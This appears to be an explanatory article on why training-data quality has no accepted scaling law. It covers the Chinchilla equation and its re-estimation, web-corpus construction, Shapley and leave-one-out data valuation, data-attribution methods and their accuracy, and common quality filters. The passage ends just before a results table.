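# Why training-data quality has no good scaling law, and why it is hard to measure

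## What does a scaling law say about training data?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a language model will perform from its size and the amount of text used to train it. Researchers fit these formulas to many small training runs and use them to plan runs that are too expensive to repeat. The method works well for the amount of text. Researchers have also proposed formulas for the quality of text, meaning how much a model gains from one collection compared with another of the same length, but none is as widely accepted. Part of the difficulty comes from what the standard laws measure and what they hold fixed.

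A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and developers count training text in tokens. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has many billions of them. Training starts with random parameters. The model computes probabilities for the next token of a real text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text sensibly.

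The loss is the average error of the model's predictions, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.4 on any text.

Training also takes compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A text that the model reads twice counts twice in D.

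### How to spend a fixed budget

Since compute depends on the product of N and D, a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that scaling laws are mainly used to find the best split of compute between model size and data.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave the first influential answer. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens and found that loss follows a power law. When data are plentiful, each doubling of model size multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The results form a nearly straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, which makes extrapolation tempting. They concluded that extra compute should go mostly into larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained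 on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, and several of the largest models of the next two years had between 175 and 530 billion parameters but were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division of compute between model size and training tokens in three ways. By all three estimates, the two should grow in about equal proportion, with a ratio near 20 tokens per parameter. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model and which developers normally lower on a schedule toward the end of a run. The 2020 study had used one schedule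 length for every model, so its losses for shorter training came from the middle of longer runs, before the learning rate had come down, and were higher than a proper short run would have produced.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that covers 57 academic and professional subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

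*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users now train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run. According to Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, recent models with downloadable weights were trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. At that scale, the supply of good text becomes a practical concern.

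### The formula, with numbers

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in one equation, now usually called the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss. The other letters are constants, which they chose to make the equation match the losses of their runs as closely as possible: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

E is the irreducible loss, an estimate of the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, since even a perfect predictor cannot know how someone's sentence will end. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite model. The coefficient A sets the size of this term, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows. Doubling N cuts it by 21%. Similarly, B/D^β is the extra loss from a finite amount of training, and doubling D cuts it by 18%. Each doubling leaves E and the other term unchanged,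 so the total loss falls by a much smaller percentage.

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the size penalty is 406.4 / (10^9)^0.34 = 0.354. With 20 billion training tokens, the data penalty is 0.536 and the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536 = 2.58. Doubling the tokens to 40 billion doubles the training compute and reduces the data penalty to 0.442 and the loss to 2.49. A loss of 2.58 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in thirteen for the right token, and 2.49 to about one in twelve.

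These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its color. The 2022 equation fitted those points badly, for two reasons. The 2022 paper had rounded its constants, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as one of that paper's lead authors later confirmed. The new fit changes the example as follows.

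| Constants | E | Size penalty, 1 billion parameters | Data penalty, 20 billion tokens | Loss | Data penalty, 40 billion tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.690 | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.58 | 0.442 | 2.49 |
| Re-estimated in 2024 | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 | 0.276 | 2.45 |

The totals change by only 0.04 or 0.05, nearly all of it from rounding, but the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters changes more. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the 2022 equation implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted the other two methods in the 2022 paper, while the corrected equation implies about 20. With the corrected constants, doubling the model instead of the text also gives a loss of 2.45, so at 20 tokens per parameter, extra compute lowers the loss by about the same amount whether it goes to a larger model or more text.

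Even with 240 good data points, the corrected fit leaves some of the constants very uncertain. Its estimate of B is 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. Researchers are also still revising the form of the equation. *Skaling* (2026) combines the Chinchilla exponents with the way the 2020 law joined N and D, and on one large set of runs it cuts the error in extrapolating to larger models to about a third. None of this work takes into account what the text contains.

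### More of the same text

D counts only tokens, so the equation predicts the same loss, 2.58, whether the 20 billion tokens in the example come from encyclopedias, court records or machine-written advertising. Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024) make this their main criticism in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, arguing that the usual laws track data quantity and model size but tend to overlook data quality. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that larger datasets help only when the text is good, but they labeled this as speculation, and their equation couldn't support it because it predicts a gain from any extra token.

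The content of the text affects the loss through the equation's constants. E reflects how unpredictable a particular body of text is, and B and β reflect how quickly models improve by reading it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted all the constants on one collection, DeepMind's MassiveText, and other data give different constants. So the equation predicts how the loss changes only if the model reads more text from the same sources in the same proportions, which statisticians would call sampling from a fixed distribution. A developer who needs twice as many tokens often cannot get them that way. The alternatives are to accept pages that an earlier filter rejected, bring in a new source, or repeat text the model has already read, all of which violate the equation's assumption.

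Clear scaling laws arguably exist only for a fixed data distribution. They relate the number of parameters and the amount of training text from that distribution to the loss on more text of the same kind. The industry now uses "scaling" more broadly, to include better data, longer reasoning and training by trial and error. These may well help, but people's confidence in scaling comes from the narrower case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experimental conditions can produce different slopes.

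A 2022 result suggests that the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and amount of training data depends little on the dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on the web collection C4 and a collection of computer code from GitHub. The best model size grew with compute to the power 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on the code, against 0.49 on MassiveText, and they suggested that their results do not depend on the dataset as long as the model reads no text twice. These exponents only describe how to divide a budget for a given dataset, so two datasets can call for the same division and still produce models of very different ability. The check was small, with four compute budgets per dataset, and both datasets were parts of MassiveText.

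Loss can also mislead when comparing datasets, because repetitive text is easy to predict. A model trained and tested on boilerplate can reach a very low loss and still be useless. Testing every model on one common text removes that flaw but favors whichever dataset most resembles the common text. Patel and Han (2026) faced this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, when they combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They replaced loss with the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, a noisier measure. Six years of better datasets reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used about a twelfth of the compute in the worked example above, so the figures may not hold for large models. At that scale, though, improvements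 in data quality, which the equation leaves out, mattered more than improvements in model design.

### How developers make a web corpus

The fixed distribution behind a scaling law results from many decisions. It usually begins with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The best-known public crawl is Common Crawl. A second program extracts the text, separating the article from the menus, advertisements and page code around it. Deduplication then removes copies, which are common on the web. Filters based on simple rules or a trained model discard or sort the remaining documents. Finally, the developers choose a mixture, which is how often the model will be trained on text from each source.

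Held describes a recent example from Marin, an open project that assembled 152 public datasets containing 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication removed 2.13 trillion tokens. The team removed another 13.7 billion from documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, because training on test questions makes a model's score meaningless. The pipeline then sorted the documents into 200 groups, based on 40 topics and five quality bands. To decide how much to take from each group, the team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments and fitted a statistical model that predicts benchmark scores from the mixture. Held notes that including some low-quality documents is still useful, because much of the text a model is given in use will be messy.

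Both classic laws rest on choices of this sort. Kaplan and colleagues used WebText2, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. They took the score as a sign that people found the page interesting or useful, so their "dataset size" counted only text that had passed a popularity filter. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on MassiveText and set the proportions by hand: 45% from its own web collection, 30% books, 10% each from C4 and news, 4% code and 1% Wikipedia. Because the sources differ greatly in size, training went through the Wikipedia portion 3.4 times on average but covered only about a fifth of the news. A Wikipedia token therefore appeared about sixteen times as often as a news token. This weighting is a strong judgment about quality, but its effect is mixed into the equation's five constants and can't be separated from everything else that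 affects them.

### Four tests for a law of quality

A formula that included quality would be as useful as the existing law if it passed four tests.

1. Developers can measure quality before training. N and D pass easily, since anyone can count them in advance. If the only way to learn the quality of a dataset is to train a model on it, the formula describes a result that the developer already has. Marin's thousand experiments give an idea of what the missing measurement costs, even when every run is small.

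2. The measure carries over to other datasets. A token of code and a token of poetry each add one to D. A quality score should likewise mean the same thing on a collection its designers never saw. Marin's own scorer needs separate thresholds for code, prose and mathematics, which suggests that a given score does not mean the same thing in all three.

3. Predictions hold at larger scale. People fit scaling laws in order to extrapolate, and the Chinchilla law has some evidence here. One of the three methods behind it used runs of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and the full Chinchilla run, at 5.76 × 10^23, was nearly two hundred times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concede that this was a single comparison, with no tests at sizes in between. A law of quality would have a harder task, because it must also get the order of the datasets right at a size where nobody has compared them.

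4. The predicted quantity reflects the abilities that developers want. The Chinchilla law is weakest on this test, because it predicts loss, and few people want a model for the sake of its loss on web pages. In 2022 the two mostly moved together. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse on four, among them college mathematics and formal logic, by margins small enough to be chance.

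Loss probably tracks ability less closely as models improve. A weak model that gets better at predicting web text gets better at nearly everything, since the web contains some of everything. Much of what a strong model still has to learn from an ordinary crawl is the habits of particular forums, the names of minor celebrities and the quirks of individual writers. The crawl also contains advanced mathematics, but so little that a further drop in average loss may barely improve the model's mathematical ability. A developer who wants a model that is better at mathematics would do well to change the training text, but a scaling law fitted on the old text can't predict the effect of that change.

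## What makes one training example more valuable than another?

Developers change the training text by choosing documents, and they usually say they choose for quality. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026), a survey of research on improving training data, finds no consensus definition of quality. In most studies, quality means that a text is correct and clean. Some also count diversity as part of quality, although a single document can't be diverse, and others measure diversity separately.

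### Three meanings of quality

Some people use "quality" to mean how correct, clear and informative the text itself is. In *What is data quality?*, Xie lists the traits that make a document look good to a reader: it is grammatical, is neither repetitive nor random, contains many general facts, and shows the reasoning behind its conclusions, as a textbook does. A reader can judge these traits without knowing anything about the model.

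Others use "quality" to mean similarity to text that someone has already judged good. A developer takes a small reference set, such as encyclopedia articles, and trains a classifier to score other documents by their similarity to it. Scoring takes little enough compute to run on billions of documents, but the scores reflect the taste of whoever picked the reference set.

Xie argues for a third meaning, usefulness to a model for a stated purpose. In this sense, data are good if a model trained on them does well at the tasks people want it for, given the type of model, compute budget and training method. A document's usefulness is the difference between the model's scores with and without that document in the training set.

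A scaling law predicts the outcome of training, so a scaling law for data quality has to define quality as usefulness. Correctness and resemblance matter because a developer can judge them before training and hope that they predict usefulness. They often do, since gibberish is bad by all three measures, but in some ordinary cases they don't.

### Four hard cases

If a training set already contains an excellent article, the model has little left to learn from a second copy, even though the copy is as correct and clear as the original and a classifier gives it the same score. In Xie's extreme example, the best document on the web has a million copies, so a developer who selects the million highest-scoring documents gets only copies of that document. Deduplication removes such copies, but it doesn't help much when fifty articles state the same fact in different words.

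A textbook similarly loses its value once a model has mastered the contents, even if the model learned them elsewhere. Training adjusts the parameters more when the prediction was worse. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the adjustment for each token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The factor is 0.5 for a token predicted with 50% probability and 0.01 for one predicted with 99% probability. A model that knows the subject will still make errors on the textbook, but mostly in predicting the author's choice of words, so further training teaches it about phrasing. The same book could be among the best texts for a weaker model.

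A page of correct, well-explained mathematics may be useless to a developer who wants a model for writing poetry, or even harmful if it takes the place of a poem in the training data. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, found a comparable effect in medical records from 22 British health centers. They estimated how much each center's records helped a model predict three kinds of cancer, and the records from Nottingham had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the whole population, but in the Nottingham records the patients with the disease were not noticeably older than the others. The Nottingham records may have been accurate, but they were a poor guide to patients elsewhere.

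A training example's value depends on what the model will be used for, and developers of general models don't know in advance what people will ask those models to do. Xie suggests averaging over the tasks users are likely to bring, but notes that it is very hard to choose tests that cover every ability a model might acquire in its initial training.

Toxic text, such as insults and slurs, looks bad to a reader and resembles nothing in a typical reference set, yet training on it can make a model easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Each version's training set contained the same amount of filtered web text from C4, plus a varying amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text rose from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points,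 and the training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. One method was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Another was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. An automated rater scored the results from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic.

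| Training text | No correction | Weak steering | Strong steering | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 | 38.9 |
| With 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone before correction, but much less toxic after it. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents the concept more separately from others, so a developer can suppress it with less damage to them. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity detected toxic text more accurately in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on C4 alone.

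Correction also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, as measured by loss. In the model trained on 10% 4chan, strong steering raised this loss from 2.62 to 3.23, a large increase, while weak steering raised it only to 2.65. Even with weak steering, that model was less toxic than the C4 model under strong steering, whose loss was 2.88. With more than 10% 4chan, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the C4 model. These results come from one small model with two runs per mixture, so the best share of 4chan could well differ elsewhere. But they show that a 4chan post can help or harm a model, depending on whether anyone corrects the model afterward and how many similar posts it has read.

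### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Usefulness can be defined exactly in several ways. One is a document's leave-one-out value, V(all documents) − V(all documents except this one), where V(S) is the score of a model trained on a set of documents S. This is how much the score would fall if the developer removed only that document before training.

Suppose a training set has three documents. A and A′ are copies of the same article, which adds 10 points to the model's score whether the set includes one copy or both. B covers something else and always adds 6, so the full set scores 16. Deleting A leaves the score at 16 because A′ remains, so the leave-one-out value of A is 0. The same is true of A′. Deleting B lowers the score to 10, so its value is 6. The three values add up to only 6, which omits the 10 points that the article contributes. A developer who deleted both copies because each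 had a value of 0 would lose those 10 points.

The Shapley value avoids this problem. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings, and Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training data. Suppose a developer starts with an empty training set, adds the documents one at a time in random order, and trains a new model after each addition. A document's Shapley value is the gain in score from adding it, averaged over all possible orders. With three documents there are six orders. A raises the score by 10 in the three orders where it comes before A′ and by nothing in the other three, so its value is 5. B raises the score by 6 in every order, so its value is 6.

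| Document | Score alone | Leave-one-out value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| A′ | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

As a formula, the Shapley value of document i among n documents is

φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that lacks document i. |S| is the number of documents in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is how many such sets have that size. For A, the four sets are the empty set, {A′}, {B} and {A′, B}. Their terms add up to 10/1 + 0/2 + 10/2 + 0/1 = 15, and a third of that is 5.

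Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions. The values add up to the full score, here 16. Documents that always make the same contribution get the same value. A document that never changes the score gets zero. If the score is the sum of the scores on several tests, a document's value is the sum of its values on those tests.

A fair division of credit can still be a poor guide to which documents to keep. A developer with room for only one document should keep A, which scores 10 alone, but both methods rank B first. The values also change when other documents are added or removed, even though the text of A stays the same. If the set contained a third copy of the article, each copy would have a Shapley value of 3.3, and if A were the only copy, its value would be 10. Because an example's value depends on the rest of the set, no score computed from the document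 alone can reproduce it.

Ghorbani and Zou also argue that a document has no universal value, because its value depends on the training method, the measure of performance and the rest of the data. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) treats dependence on one fixed dataset as a fundamental limitation, and instead uses a document's average value over many datasets drawn from the same source. This average is steadier, but it still depends on the source. For example, the average value of A would be low in a source full of copies of A.

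The computation also grows quickly, because each added document doubles the number of possible training sets. The three-document example has eight, and forty documents have more than a trillion. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sampled random orders for adding the data and stopped each one when further additions barely changed the score. This worked for training sets of around a thousand patients and for models that take seconds to train, and in one test, removing the lowest-valued records improved the model. Marin's collection is far larger, with 18.7 billion documents.

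### Estimating value without retraining for every example

Since nobody can retrain a language model once per document, researchers estimate what retraining would show. The field calls this data attribution.

**Influence functions** come from statistics, and Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) is the usual reference for their use in machine learning. The idea is to give a document slightly less weight in training, work out how fast the model's output changes, and extend that rate in a straight line until the weight reaches zero, which amounts to removal. The estimated effect of training document i on the model's output for a test text z is

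g(z) · H⁻¹ · g(i)

Here g(i) is the gradient for document i, a list of how fast the loss on that document changes as each parameter changes. g(z) is the corresponding list for the model's output on the test text. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the final parameters. Multiplying g(i) by the inverse of H gives the direction in which removing the document would shift the parameters. Comparing that shift with g(z) shows whether it helps or hurts on the test text. Under one common convention, used in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that the model would be less confident in its prediction without the document.

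A model with a single parameter shows how the estimate works. Suppose training finds the number with the smallest total squared error from 2, 4, 6 and 12, which is their mean, 6. At that point, half the squared error for the example 12 has a gradient of 6 − 12 = −6 and a curvature of 1. The estimated effect of removing this example is −6/4 = −1.5, which would move the parameter to 4.5. Retraining on 2, 4 and 6 gives 4, so the estimated change is in the right direction but a quarter too small. With a thousand numbers, it would be only 0.1% too small.

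The formula is harder to apply to large neural networks. It assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it, and neither is true of a language model. The Hessian of a model with 1 billion parameters also has 10^18 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. EK-FAC is a widely used approximation.

**Datamodels** instead learn the effects of training examples from many real training runs. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, chose random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labeled images, and trained an image classifier on each half. For a given test image, they recorded how strongly each classifier favored the right answer, then fitted a linear equation with one weight per training image. To predict the result for a new half, they added up the weights of the images in it. They expected any one prediction to depend on few training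 images, so they included a penalty in the fit that pushed most weights to zero.

The same classifiers were used for every test image, so studying more test images required no extra training runs. Even so, the random halves alone took 300,000 runs. The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average results of real training. The study also found that, for about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4% of the set) was enough to make the classifier get that image wrong.

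**TRAK**, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced, aims for similar accuracy with far fewer runs. It has five steps.

1. Replace the trained model with a linear approximation around its final parameters. Each example's gradient then serves as a description of that example.
2. Shrink the gradients, which have millions of entries or more, by multiplying them with a random matrix. A few thousand numbers are enough to preserve most of the similarities between examples.
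3. Score each training example with a formula that statisticians already use for logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no predictions.
4. Do this for several models, each trained on a different random part of the data, and average the results. This reduces noise and also helps with duplicates, because the effect of A is visible in a model that never saw A′.
5. Set small scores to zero.

TRAK roughly matched datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation in tests on image classifiers and a small language model that classified sentences by whether they answered a question.

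### How well do the estimates match retraining?

Park and colleagues also proposed what is now the standard test, the linear datamodeling score. A researcher trains models on many random subsets of the data and records a result for each, such as the loss on a test text. For each subset, the researcher also adds up the estimated values of its documents. The score is the rank correlation between these sums and the results. It is 1 if the estimates put all subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

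*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after further training on Wikipedia text. The study retrained the model 400 times and compared four methods.

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few saved stages of the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
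| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

A rank correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in the ranks. TrackStar's correlation accounts for about 3%, although Quirke and colleagues say it scales best to large training sets. Averaging helps, and in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) reached 0.46 on a similar task when they combined EK-FAC estimates from ten models and averaged five retrainings per subset. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a best score of 0.11 on a language model with 14 million parameters, after a wide search for good settings.

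*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backward through the actual training run to calculate exactly how a small change in each document's weight would have changed the outcome. When 1% of the data was removed at random, its predictions correlated with the real results at 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The older methods did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

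But MAGIC predicts only what one particular run would have produced with the same starting parameters and the same order of examples, while a developer planning a new run wants to know what will happen on average. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging over several runs would estimate this too, but would take more compute. Each predicted quantity already takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The predictions also become less accurate as more data are removed, because they rely on a straight-line estimate that gets worse with distance, and developers who filter a crawl often remove most of it.

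All of these language-model scores come from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small dataset. The test needs hundreds of retrainings, so nobody can run it on the initial training of a large model. The best evidence on accuracy therefore comes from much easier conditions than the ones that matter for a scaling law.

Attribution methods do worse when many documents state the same fact. Yu and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts that it could not have learned anywhere else, then tested whether the methods could find the documents stating them. When only one document stated each fact, TRAK found that document about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. A simple search for matching words did better, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

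The factor 1 − p is part of the reason. Once the model predicts a fact confidently, the gradient on the tokens that taught it almost vanishes, and the rest of the document dominates the score. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The low scores were still right in one sense, because if 50 documents state a fact, removing one changes almost nothing, and its leave-one-out value is close to zero. Finding where the model learned a fact therefore requires a different measure from deciding which documents to delete.

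Adding up individual values causes another error, even when each value is correct. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of documents. Groups 1 and 2 are interchangeable, groups 3 and 4 are interchangeable, and the model succeeds only if it has read at least one group from each pair. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of one quarter. Groups 1 and 2 therefore have the same total value as groups 1 and 3, one half, although the model fails with the first combination and succeeds with the second. Any formula that treats the quality of a dataset as the sum or average of the quality of its documents has the same problem.

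### Why one document disappears in the noise

Training twice on the same documents produces two different models, because the random starting parameters and the order of the text differ. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) describe each run as one draw from a range of possible models. Removing a document may change that range in more than one way. In one of their small examples, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing its neighbor hardly changed the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

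The order of examples can also change the estimates. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence functions, TRAK and a related method called TracIn give inconsistent scores when the training examples are reshuffled. In one comparison, an example's influence was high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later.

Vary and colleagues measured this noise by comparing the variance between runs on the same data with the variance from swapping one random half of the dataset for another. For image classifiers trained from scratch, the noise was 3.43 times as large as the variance from swapping data. The ratios were lower for two fine-tuned language models, at 0.19 and 0.39, probably because every run started from the same trained parameters.

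Noise of this kind lowers the score of even a perfect method. The measured correlation is the true correlation divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio and R is the number of retrainings per subset. With one retraining per subset, a perfect method would score 0.48 on the image classifiers. On GPT-2, with a ratio of 0.39 and five retrainings per subset, it would score about 0.96. Noise in the test therefore explains very little of the gap between 0.46 and 1 on that task, and most of the gap comes from errors in the estimates.

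Removing one document is a far smaller change than removing half a dataset. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the Chinchilla law predicts that removing an ordinary document of 1,000 tokens raises the loss by about 7.5 billionths. If the loss varies by about 0.001 from run to run, a researcher would need about 36 billion runs with the document and 36 billion without it just for the average difference to be as large as its standard error.

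This applies to ordinary documents and to a broad measure such as average loss. A document that is the only source for some fact can visibly affect how a model answers questions about that fact, as the experiment with invented facts shows. But a developer can't judge a whole pool by looking for such cases one question at a time.

Removing a group of documents has an effect that is easier to measure than that of removing one. The effect grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group, and the number of runs needed to detect it falls with its square, so a group of a thousand similar documents needs about a millionth as many runs as one document. In the same example, removing 1% of the training text raises the predicted loss by 0.0015, and fewer than ten runs each with and without that text would usually be enough to detect the increase.

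Even rough estimates of individual documents' value can be useful for judging groups of documents, because the errors partly cancel. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology that could be misused, and used MAGIC to estimate how much each token had contributed to the model's knowledge of the subject. They then retrained it without the 10% of tokens with the highest estimates. The loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. The selected tokens clearly mattered more as a group than random ones, though this doesn't show that the estimate for any single token was right.

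Xie reaches a similar position by starting from the definition of quality. A developer builds a web corpus by setting up a process with certain sources, filters and proportions, rather than by choosing documents one by one. Xie therefore defines quality as a property of that process, measured by the average result of training on the datasets it produces. A scaling law could in principle describe quality in this sense, because each process can supply datasets of different sizes. But the value of a group of documents is weak evidence of the value of any one of them. A filter that improves the average result will still discard some useful documents and keep some useless ones, and no practical experiment can identify them.

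## What do quality scores measure?

Nobody can train a model with and without each document in a crawl, so developers use quality scores instead. A quality score is a number, computed before training, that developers hope predicts how useful a document will be. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) sorts the usual filters into hand-written rules, trained classifiers and cutoffs on a measured quantity such as perplexity. Many developers now also ask a large language model to rate documents. If one of these scores measured usefulness, a scaling law could include it alongside model size and training tokens.

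### How developers compute the scores

A hand-written rule computes a simple statistic and rejects documents beyond some threshold. C4's rules, for example, removed lines that don't end in a punctuation mark and pages that contain a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, chose rules more systematically for FineWeb, an open dataset of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. They compared more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse version of the same crawl and found 16 promising thresholds. They tested each threshold by training models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens, then kept the three rules that helped most. These rules remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter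 than 30 characters. Together, they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

Filtering rules made for prose can fail on other text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that standard rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the company's curated web collections of mathematics, code and science, probably because formulas and code look like broken prose.

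Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a low perplexity also means good predictions. To use it as a score, a developer trains a small reference model on trusted text and keeps the documents the model predicts well. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a large comparison of ways to build training sets, used a reference model with 154 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. Both clean, encyclopedic prose and repetitive text can have low perplexity.

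A classifier trained on a reference set also needs bad examples, usually a random sample of web pages. A document's score is the estimated probability that it came from the reference set. DataComp-LM trained fastText, a fast classifier whose only inputs are the words and pairs of neighboring words in a document, on 200,000 examples of each kind and kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. Its best reference set consisted of answers to users' instructions and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the documents selected with this set averaged 41.0 across 22 benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Changing only the reference set, to Wikipedia, lowered the average to 35.7.

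Language-model ratings are based on written criteria instead of examples. Penedo and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Following the prompt, the model adds points one at a time: the first for some basic information on an educational topic, the third for coherent text that introduces key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth for text perfectly suited to teaching young pupils. The prompt focuses on grade-school and middle-school knowledge because the researchers didn't want the model to favor highly technical pages.

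Rating all of FineWeb with such a large model would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small model to imitate its ratings. The small model still took 6,000 GPU hours to score the whole dataset. They kept the pages that scored at least 3 and called the result FineWeb-Edu, which contains 1.3 trillion tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), lowering the cutoff to 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many.

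### How far the scores agree

If all these scores measured the same property, they would rank documents in roughly the same order. In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) computed 25 scores for 200,000 documents and compared the rankings. Surface statistics such as the number of words and sentences had rank correlations above 0.85 with each other. Scores for similarity to different reference sets, such as books and Wikipedia, had correlations above 0.95 with each other. But ratings by trained models mostly had correlations below 0.6 with the other scores.

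The researchers also used individual scores to select 30 billion tokens from the same pool and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection. The table gives some of the results, as percentages of correct answers.

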